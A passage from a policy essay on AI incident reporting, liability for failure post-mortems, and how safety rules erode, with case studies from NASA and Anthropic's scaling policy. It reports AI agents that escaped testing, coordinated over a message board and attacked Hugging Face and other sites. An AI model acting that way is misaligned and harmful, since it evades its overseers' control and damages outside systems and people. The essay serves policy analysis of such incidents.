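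Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts model testing outside the AI Office's authority. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". That wording alone seems a poor fit for a model that a company intends to sell. But if the lawyers' broader argument succeeds, the EU's duty to report would not cover most of the agent breakouts of 2026, because they happened in tests.

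### How much developers should have to report

GovAI thinks the existing laws are too narrow and makes seven recommendations. The table below pairs each one with a weakness that the events of 2026 exposed.

| GovAI's recommendation | Weakness in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages weeks before the breach and had no clear duty to tell anyone |
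| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Most of the known breakouts happened during tests |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | OpenAI chose which dates the outside researchers could examine |
| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source | Researchers found agents attacking websites and could not identify the model or its operator |
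| Specify which data developers must preserve | Companies set their own limits on how long they keep logs |
| Test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly | Google disclosed its cases only after a newspaper asked |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Several developers had incidents through the same outside testing company |

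The argument for including near misses in reporting requirements is strong, because luck often determines how much harm an agent does. ICAO makes the same point about aviation accidents and serious incidents. A law that requires reports only after an injury will miss many of the events that developers could learn from without anyone being hurt.

A wider reporting duty also needs a short deadline. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders found agents using a message board. If that had been a reportable near miss with a 15-day deadline, OpenAI could have waited until 12 July to report it, after the attack on Hugging Face had begun. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June, but it would have helped only if the staff had recognised the significance of what they had found.

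In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for widening the duty in another direction. The RAISE Act applies to developers whose models take a great deal of money and computing power to train, but they argue that the danger of an agent depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. As an example, they cite a computer worm that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026, which ran on publicly available AI models and adapted as it spread. The developer of such a model cannot see what happens on other people's computers, so Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to the companies that adapt and deploy models. They also think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports cheaper to file.

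However, a broad duty to report could overwhelm the authority that receives the reports. Anthropic's search of its own records for break-ins flagged millions of transcripts. If a vague definition of a near miss led companies to send an authority even a small part of such material, its staff could not read it all. Aviation has had this problem with far fewer reports. Controllers' warnings about helicopters near Reagan National Airport were a tiny share of the mandatory reports about that airspace.

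McGregor objects to starting broadly for political reasons. Governments have collected reports of security flaws for decades, and most people accept that this helps companies as well as the public. A list of harms is different because it can help people sue powerful companies. His example is the American agency for consumer products, whose authority to publish data about hazards was hard to win and remains contested. He therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, label the data clearly as such, and add other safety incidents once they have the staff and systems to handle them.

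McGregor wrote this in June, and the break-ins made public in the following months strengthen the case. A register of security incidents would have included Hugging Face, RubyGems and the Medicare portal. It would probably have left out the visa applications and the false murder tip, because the agents used public forms and hacked nothing. It would also have left out chatbots that encourage self-harm and algorithms that wrongly accuse people of fraud, whose victims might wait years for the second stage. Starting with security is sensible only if legislators set a date for the second stage.

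Mandatory and voluntary reporting can also work side by side. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine safety-critical industries and treats the threshold for mandatory reports and the channels for voluntary ones as related choices. A reasonable rule would require developers to report whenever an AI agent enters an outsider's computer system without permission, whatever the damage. Developers can usually confirm such an entry more quickly than they can assess harm, and the rule would have settled the argument over Hugging Face. Less serious near misses could go to a voluntary channel, like the one NASA runs for pilots.

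### Whether reports reach other developers

The EU designed its reporting duties mainly to inform authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as the first aim, meaning that authorities should spot harmful patterns early, and accountability as the second. An authority that spots a pattern could warn other companies, but GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to share their lessons routinely across the industry. California's annual summary may help legislators see how many incidents occurred, but engineers are unlikely to learn from it which setting to check, because the details are combined and delayed by up to a year.

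In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had an agreement to share information with each other about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found it unclear how the agreement was being used. Exploitable flaws might include a test environment that someone had left connected to the internet. But the threats the agreement describes are mostly attacks on models by outsiders, and the 2026 attacks were carried out by models.

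The federal agencies' practices include notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly. Hoefer writes that companies can send reports of incidents and near misses to all three agencies. The agencies have not yet decided what they will pass on. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, listed sharing incident information as an area for future work.

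Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models because OpenAI had publicly announced the Hugging Face breach. This is the best-documented case of one developer learning from another in 2026, and official reports played no visible part in it.

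## Legal liability and the candour of failure reports

By mid-November 2026, four campaign groups had cited the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in a lawsuit against Anthropic and four other AI developers (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Google, another defendant, had confirmed its own break-ins only after a newspaper asked. A company that expects to be sued whatever it publishes may still worry that a frank account of a failure will weaken its position.

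### How a post-mortem becomes evidence

In an American civil suit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. State attorneys general can also use subpoenas to legally demand records while they decide whether to sue. A post-mortem is an obvious document to ask for because it contains the company's own engineers' explanation of what went wrong.

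Suppose a thousand of the clothing shop's customers sue together for negligence over the wrong refund period. They have to show that the shop failed to take reasonable care. They obtain the post-mortem and learn that the clerk reported the error in March but the team fixed it only in June. Refunds lost after the clerk's report then look like the result of a choice, rather than of an honest mistake like those lost earlier. Without the post-mortem, the customers might never learn about the clerk's report.

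Lawyers already use AI companies' records as evidence of what the companies knew. In a suit against OpenAI on behalf of an anonymous plaintiff, the law firm Edelson PC (2026) relied on an internal safety flag and on the company's reply to a complaint.

Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to keep the relevant documents, including any post-mortem, and courts can penalise it for destroying them. A lawyer worried about liability therefore has to intervene before anyone writes anything down. The engineers may then discuss the cause only by phone, or describe it too vaguely to be useful. The size of this effect is hard to measure because outsiders can't count the post-mortems that nobody wrote.

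### McGregor's explanation for the missing archive

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database expecting companies and governments to collect and share incidents too. In June 2026, eight years after he began, he wrote that this had not happened, and he blamed liability. Tort law, which governs compensation for harm, requires a claimant to prove that harm occurred. An incident record documents that harm, so the companies best able to explain a failure have the most to lose by explaining it.

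McGregor points to a trial in March 2026 in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with about two thousand similar suits waiting on the outcome. Legal pressure on AI developers has grown since he wrote. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs or groups of plaintiffs brought complaints against OpenAI in one week in October.

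His explanation fits the incentives, but he offers no interviews or internal documents to show that companies stayed silent for this reason. They might also want to hide weaknesses from attackers or product details from rivals, or see no benefit in sharing. Some companies publish despite the risk. Cloudflare explained its November 2025 outage in detail on the same day, and Anthropic released the full transcript of its worst break-in. Liability is probably one of several reasons for the missing archive.

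McGregor observes that many companies collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information but are not labelled as harm. Using a different label gives little legal protection, though, because a court will ask whether a document is relevant, whatever the company calls it.

McGregor proposes that a company's own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase the company's liability. After the coat incident, for example, the engineers would explain the failure to a lawyer, and the company would then issue a rule that chatbots must take answers about refunds from the page that customers see. McGregor is working on the design with Arcadia Impact.

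Having lawyers commission a post-mortem would protect less than it seems to. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company can keep its employees' communications with its lawyers confidential, but not the underlying facts. An engineer would still have to testify about what she knew. Courts also protect documents that a company prepares because of a lawsuit, but in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court concluded that the bank would have wanted a similar one for business reasons anyway. The same objection would apply to a post-mortem written mainly to improve engineering.

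The remedy would also fail to produce the shared archive that McGregor wanted. The shop's engineers would get a useful rule, perhaps without the story that explains it, and might avoid a repeat, but engineers at other companies would get nothing.

### What companies tell investors

American securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and companies can be liable for misleading them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies' SEC filings mention the harms that AI systems later cause.

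The study covered 9,001 incidents from the three main public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had supplied or used the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about AI risk into MIT's 24 risk subdomains. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model agreed closely with a human coder (kappa = 0.92).

An incident counted as disclosed if the company's filings mentioned the same type of risk. In November 2024, for instance, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings didn't mention that type of harm.

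For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after the event:

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. They also seldom connected a warning to an actual event, and themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. When they had disclosed a risk before an incident, they left the passage about it unchanged in 45% of cases and made only unspecific changes in another 44%.

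Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies tend to mention a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. Someone whose privacy a company violates can complain or sue, but no particular person has a claim when the quality of public information declines.

Liability seems to produce disclosure here, but this is compatible with McGregor because risk warnings and post-mortems have different legal effects. A warning that chatbots may give wrong answers helps defend a company against investors who later claim that it hid the danger, whereas an explanation of why its chatbot gave a particular wrong answer helps the customer who is suing. Liability could therefore lead companies to write more warnings and fewer explanations. The lack of specific changes after incidents is consistent with this, but a simpler explanation is that one failure rarely matters to investors in a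 company as large as Alphabet.

The study's matching is generous. Two coders checked 94 incidents that the study had counted as disclosed both before and after the event, and confirmed that the passage described the harm in 89. But almost half of those 89 matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. The share of incidents that companies never disclosed also depends on the categories used. It falls from 50% with MIT's 24 subdomains to 42% with its seven broad domains.

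The sample also leaves out developers that were not registered with the SEC, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The researchers could see only what companies disclosed, so they couldn't directly test McGregor's explanation, which depends on what companies feared.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about its precautions. Californian officials had said that OpenAI did not have to report the breach under SB 53, but the company could still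 be sued under other laws.

OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), a summary of Guardian and BBC coverage. The allegations remain unproven.

OpenAI had published its technical report on the breach in August, so it would be easy to assume that its candour gave the state its case. The evidence is more mixed:

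| Material in the complaint | Likely or possible source |
|---|---|
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI's private statements to the attorney general's office |
| About 1,200 agents used a message board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face | The outside investigation published in August gives the same figures |
| The attackers took roughly 17,600 actions | Hugging Face's own interim report gives a similar figure |
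| OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the weeks before | OpenAI's technical report describes such signs |
| OpenAI promised secure test environments and robust monitoring | OpenAI's earlier statements to the public |

The message-board and action counts come from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted article that cites the complaint. Officials were reading published incident reports. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), writing to OpenAI on 4 August on behalf of several states, cited Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 actions.

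Bonta's office probably took many of the complaint's details from published accounts, although matching figures don't prove where California got them. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the suit also rests partly on the attorney general's own investigation. The complaint conflicts with OpenAI's technical report on one point. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, whereas the report describes an internal alert that led OpenAI to its agents.

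OpenAI's published account may therefore have helped the state, but the suit doesn't depend on it alone. The claim that OpenAI misled the public depends more on its earlier promises about safety than on its later account of the failure. A company can reduce the risk of such a claim by promising only what it does, without making its post-mortems less candid.

The figure of 80 is better evidence for McGregor's argument. OpenAI gave it to investigators privately, and it became one of the most widely reported facts in the case. But part of its force comes from the gap between it and the number of such incidents OpenAI had disclosed, which was only 27 according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If OpenAI had published all 80, Bonta could still have used the total but not the gap. He also accuses the company of thwarting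 his investigation by withholding details. Cautious lawyers could take the suit as a reason either to admit less or to publish everything early.

The state wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, as well as repayment of improper gains and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. They could be far higher if the court counted each person whom OpenAI misled, but the court orders may matter more in either case.

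### What legal protections cover

Other fields protect some failure reports from use in court. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* recommended such protection for hospitals, and Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005. A hospital can now send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed expert body. The analysis then becomes privileged, so a patient who sues generally can't obtain it or use it as evidence. The organisation can compare reports from many hospitals and share lessons that don't identify anyone.

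In aviation, federal law bars the use of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages. Families who sued over the collision near Reagan National Airport could not use the NTSB's statement of probable cause, but they could use its investigators' factual reports and hire experts to interpret them. Pilots who report to NASA have a different protection, which covers penalties rather than damages.

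A third rule, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, bars a claimant from using a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent. Without it, a company might hesitate to make repairs while a lawsuit was pending.

| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-safety privilege | Analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation | Medical records, other original records, documents kept for another purpose, and some evidence of crimes |
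| Bar on NTSB reports | The NTSB's conclusions in suits for damages | Investigators' factual reports and the companies' own records |
| Rule 407 | Later repairs as proof of negligence | Repairs as proof of something else, such as that a fix was feasible; often the post-mortem that proposed them |
| Proposed AI safe harbours | Companies that report early and candidly | Which penalties or claims the company would escape, and what it must do to qualify |

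The effect of the safe harbours that GovAI wants to test would depend heavily on what they protect companies from. If a safe harbour only waived fines, victims could still sue, so the company might still be afraid to report. If it kept the report out of court, victims could sue but would have less evidence. If it blocked their claims altogether, the company could report without fear of being sued by victims, but they would have to bear their own losses.

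California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but this protection is much narrower because it is not a privilege in court. A claimant could still ask the company for its own records of the incident.

### What victims and the public could lose

Legal protection for failure reports can hide negligence, because the most useful evidence of carelessness is often a warning that somebody ignored. If a privileged review had been the only record of the message boards that OpenAI's staff noticed in May and June, a court might have accepted that nobody could have foreseen the July attack.

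Victims of AI failures also depend unusually heavily on the company's records. If an algorithm rejects someone's claim for benefits, that person can't inspect it and may not know that an algorithm was involved. The company's analysis could be the only explanation of the decision. Florida's voters faced a similar question about hospitals in 2004 and gave patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents. Hospitals later argued that the federal privilege covered some of these records, but in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the privilege did not protect reports that Florida law required hospitals to make or keep.

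A privilege may also let a company publish the findings that suit it and keep the rest confidential, and outsiders could not tell what was missing. OpenAI's August report called the Hugging Face breach an outlier. The company later admitted to more than 80 losses of control, a number the public learned because a state official had the power to ask for it. That number makes the description look doubtful, although many of those incidents may have been much less serious.

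Companies that fear having to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and that Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. They attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. They also cite a study of American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

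### Protecting the analysis but not the facts

The usual reply is that a law can protect a company's analysis of a failure without protecting the underlying facts. Under such a law, the shop's customers could obtain their conversations with the chatbot, the old help file and the clerk's message from March, but not the part of the post-mortem in which an engineer writes that the team should have tested the chatbot after changing the policy. The engineers could then criticise their own work more freely, and the customers could still prove their case.

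This works fairly well in aviation, where an independent body collects the facts and publishes them. A crash also leaves wreckage and recordings that other experts can examine. With AI, the company usually holds all the evidence and may delete it on a schedule. If the shop keeps its chatbot logs for 30 days and finishes its post-mortem on day 40, the analysis may contain the only surviving record of the facts.

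Even complete logs may be of little use to a claimant without the analysis. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for break-ins, and a claimant who received all of them without the search results would have almost no chance of finding the relevant ones. A fair rule would therefore also require the company to hand over a list of the relevant transcripts.

Fact and analysis can also be hard to separate. "The on-call staff saw the message board on 27 June" is a fact, while "they should have stopped the run" is a judgement. What the staff understood at the time falls in between, and an internal interview may be the only record of it. A lawyer could question them under oath two years later, but by then they might not remember.

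A law could partly solve these problems by making protection conditional on preserving the logs and writing a separate, unprotected timeline of who knew what and when. A company that concealed or falsified facts would lose the protection. Under such a law, California could still have demanded the number and dates of incidents from OpenAI, and much of Bonta's complaint about the subpoenas concerns that kind of information.

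But a company's lawyers would also fear such a timeline most. In the shop's case, the most damaging sentence is that a clerk reported the error in March. Because that is a fact, a privilege for analysis would not make it safer to admit the delay, only to discuss why the team delayed and how to prevent it from happening again. The privilege would probably make post-mortems more thorough at companies that already write them, but do less to persuade a company that prefers to write nothing.

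Near misses seem a sensible place to try a privilege, because no victim needs the evidence yet, though one may later. When OpenAI's staff found the message board in June, it had not yet led to the attack on Hugging Face. Two weeks later, the date they found it was important evidence, so even a privilege for near misses would have to let courts see such dates.

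## How safety rules are lost, and how an archive could record it

When the clothing shop stopped checking its chatbot's refund answers, it lost a safeguard but had no incident to report. This is erosion, in which small changes that each seem reasonable gradually weaken a safety rule or practice. The best-known study of erosion is about the American space shuttle.

### Challenger and Columbia

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The rubber O-rings meant to seal the joint had stiffened in the cold.

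NASA had known for years that the rings had a problem. The gas was never supposed to damage them, but engineers found erosion on a ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They analysed the damage and made repairs, and NASA continued the flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk.

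The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She described a five-step cycle in which engineers found a sign of danger, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each review compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted rather than with the original design. A ring slightly more eroded than the last therefore looked like a small change, even when the total departure from the design was large.

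The successful flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Challenger's last launch was the programme's 25th. If every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance that the first 24 would all succeed was 0.96²⁴, or about 38%.

Managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, which allowed them to accept a known risk in writing. Vaughan rejected the explanation that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. In 1985, after the O-rings suffered worse damage than before, NASA formally barred further launches until it had dealt with the problem, then waived the bar for the flights that followed. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can become normal to people inside an organisation. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned about the cold, but they did not have enough data to persuade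 the managers.

On 1 February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. NASA's design requirements allowed no debris to hit the shuttle. Yet photographs showed foam coming off on 65 of the 79 flights that investigators could check, and NASA had come to treat foam loss as a maintenance issue to handle between flights.

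The board that investigated the Columbia accident concluded that NASA's organisation had failed in much the same way as it had before Challenger. NASA had strengthened its safety office after the earlier accident, but by 2003 the safety staff had too little independence to challenge the managers. The board expected the renewed caution after Columbia to fade as well, so it recommended changes to the organisation.

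*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, says that Vaughan largely wrote the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so the board's conclusion does not independently confirm her theory. The photographs of the foam are better evidence because they show, without relying on her theory, that NASA departed from a written requirement on most flights for two decades.

### Pressure from cost and workload

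Vaughan explained how a group comes to accept a danger, and Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described what pushes people towards it. In a 1997 paper, he pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving inside three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can do, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe.

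Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overwork. Both pressures act every day and have visible benefits. Together they move the work towards the safety boundary, which nobody can see clearly. Safety researchers often call this movement drift.

Extra safeguards can hide how close a system is to the boundary. If a system has three safeguards and people drop one, usually nothing happens because the other two still work. Rasmussen gave the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The people who designed the ship, planned its timetable and managed its passengers had each made choices that suited their own part of the work, and none of them could easily see how those choices combined.

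The shop's switch to a weekly sample is a small-scale example of the model. It saved time immediately, and it worked as well as the old check as long as the shop's policies stayed the same.

### The problem of seeing drift in time

Drift is much easier to identify after an accident, partly because of hindsight bias. Accident investigations also leave out the relaxed rules that did no harm. Suppose organisations relax 1,000 safety rules in a decade, and ten of these changes each contribute to a separate accident. Investigators will find a relaxed rule in all ten cases, but a person who had raised the alarm about all 1,000 changes would have been wrong 990 times.

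Vaughan and Rasmussen both worked backwards from disasters, so their accounts can't show how often the same process ends harmlessly. Engineers accept small departures from a design all the time, and many of these decisions are correct. NASA's reviews of the O-rings probably looked much like its reviews of parts that never failed.

This criticism weakens any claim that drift predicts accidents, but it is also a reason to keep better records. If organisations recorded each rule when they relaxed it, researchers could compare the changes that led to accidents with those that did not. People responsible for a rule could also compare today's practice with the original, which NASA's reviewers failed to do.

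### What an entry would contain

An archive of lapsed rules would hold one entry for each rule, and the people in charge would add to it whenever someone changed or suspended the rule. One name for such an archive is a "Decay Codex", though no published work seems to describe it under that name. The shop's entry might look like this:

| Field | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | An employee checks the chatbot's refund answers after every policy change |
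| Reason | The chatbot answers from a help file that staff update by hand |
| Failure behind it | In its first month, the chatbot quoted an old delivery charge to 40 customers |
| First change | March: a weekly sample replaces the check |
| Who approved it, and why | The head of customer service, because the team was short of staff before a sale |
| Second change | June: the checking stops |
| Who approved it, and why | Nobody; the employee moved to another team |
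| When to reconsider | After the sale, or at the next change to the returns policy |

The last row is easy to leave out, but it may be the most useful, because a temporary waiver can easily become permanent without a date or condition for reconsidering it. The head of customer service had a good reason in March, but it no longer applied once the sale ended.

Software engineers already keep something similar. In 2011 the programmer Michael Nygard proposed that teams write a short record of each important design decision, its context and its expected consequences. When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record, marks it as superseded and links it to the new one. Nygard wanted to help newcomers, who otherwise have to follow or change an old decision without knowing the reasons for it. With such a record, the engineer who inherited a chatbot that could not discuss pricing on Tuesdays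 could have looked up why.

Decision records only capture changes that somebody decided to make. Nobody decided to end the shop's checks in June, so nobody would have written a record. The yearly review of helicopter routes near Washington may have lapsed in the same way, since the FAA could produce no record of it. To catch such lapses, an archive needs an owner for each rule who regularly confirms that people still follow it. If the owner does not reply, the entry should include that too.

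### An entry for Anthropic's commitment to pause

AI companies publish some of their safety rules, so outsiders can write archive entries for them. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. The policy defined levels of safety measures, with stricter ones for more capable models. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause the development of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British support for such policies, the company described this commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

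In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 ended that commitment in February 2026.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Pause development or delay release whenever safety measures fall behind the models' abilities (19 September 2023) |
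| Reason | A model might cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, through misuse or by acting on its own |
| Failure behind it | None; the rule was a precaution |
| Change | Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what its competitors do (24 February 2026) |
| Who approved it | The board, if Anthropic followed its usual procedure; the public changelog gives no names or votes |
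| Stated grounds | Unclear thresholds, slow government action, and safety measures that one company may be unable to achieve alone |
| Replacement | Public safety goals, regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and promises to delay that depend on competitors |
| When to reconsider | No date set |

One reason Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement was that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. On the hardest safety measures, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security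 against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible. The company could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, puts more weight on competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

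This is the pressure that Rasmussen described, but Anthropic rewrote the policy openly and published its reasons rather than drifting into the decision. It also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the commitment in anticipation of a problem. A later reader can use the entry to check whether the problem ever appeared.

The conditional promises are much narrower than the old one. Anthropic will delay development if it has clear evidence that it leads in highly capable AI. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained their own catastrophic risks, and it has not yet matched them. It accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. In April 2026 it added that it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances.

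### Smaller changes before and after

The entry for February 2026 covers one large change. The changelog in the current policy also lists smaller ones, which are closer to erosion as Vaughan described it. A selection shows that they went in both directions:

| Date | What changed | Anthropic's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The longest interval between full tests of a model rises from three months to six | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing |
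| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests before it builds models at the current level | Dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels |
| May 2025 | A security standard no longer has to protect against sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by outsiders is likelier |
| April 2026 | A trust that oversees the company may request outside reviews of risk reports | None given |
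| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance | Some of the information is too sensitive for a growing company |

The 2024 change followed a missed deadline. In a review of its first year under the policy, which remains on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to show the required safety margin. The new version lengthened the testing interval and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

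Anthropic failed to meet a rule and then loosened it, which a sceptic could call the normalisation of deviance. But it disclosed the failures, judged that they posed minimal risk, and argued that the extra days had produced better tests. That seems reasonable for a three-day delay. The margin is more worrying, because Anthropic wrote that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

The archive should also record the timing of the May 2025 change. Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it first put the standard into effect. Its argument about insiders may well be right, but readers would want to know whether the company could have met the earlier wording, which the changelog does not cover.

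### What the old text is good for

Events in November 2026 showed why somebody should keep old versions of safety rules. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with a bot, reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. Five days earlier, the evaluator METR had published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside review of the company's August risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

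Version 2.2 required Anthropic to secure any model that could cause such an acceleration against at least theft by states, and to specify the safeguards before training or deploying it. The current version instead recommends roughly that level of protection for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, and risk reports with outside review.

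A reader with only the current policy could check whether Anthropic is carrying out those plans, but would need the earlier version to check whether it has the security it once considered the minimum. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic has redefined the threshold several times since 2025, and because its November statement concerned future models, so the old rule might not have applied yet.

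On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. So the company can still delay a model without a rule that forces it to. But it chose the length and conditions itself, and the delay may not have been very costly, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. A commitment matters most when keeping it is expensive, and this case does not show whether Anthropic would delay a model under those circumstances.

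### Existing efforts to track changes

Anthropic keeps part of such an archive itself. It publishes every version of the policy since 2023, a changelog and, for some versions, a marked-up comparison with the previous text. In May 2026 its policy page linked to comparisons for four versions but not for version 3.0, which changed the most. A comparison of two almost entirely different texts might have been hard to read, but without one, outsiders had to work out for themselves what had been removed.

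*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, describes how the old commitment to pause worked and what replaced it. The analysis is valuable, but it covers one change at one company, and nobody is obliged to analyze the next change.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves each safety goal that the company has completed or meaningfully modified, with its original wording and target date. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around the company's safeguards that would do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic completed this in October 2026, almost three months early. It has also promised to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it. Few organisations have a written rule against this, and the original wording lets readers check whether Anthropic follows it.

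Outside archives are more independent but can fall behind. AGORA, a collection of laws and policies on AI, has an entry titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* with a summary, dates and a link to the source. In June 2026 the entry still described the version from October 2024, so it did not mention that the commitment to pause had ended four months earlier. Open Terms Archive uses software to save companies' terms and policies at regular intervals. The software detects a changed sentence quickly, but a person still has to decide whether the change weakens a safeguard.

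### When dropping a rule is an improvement

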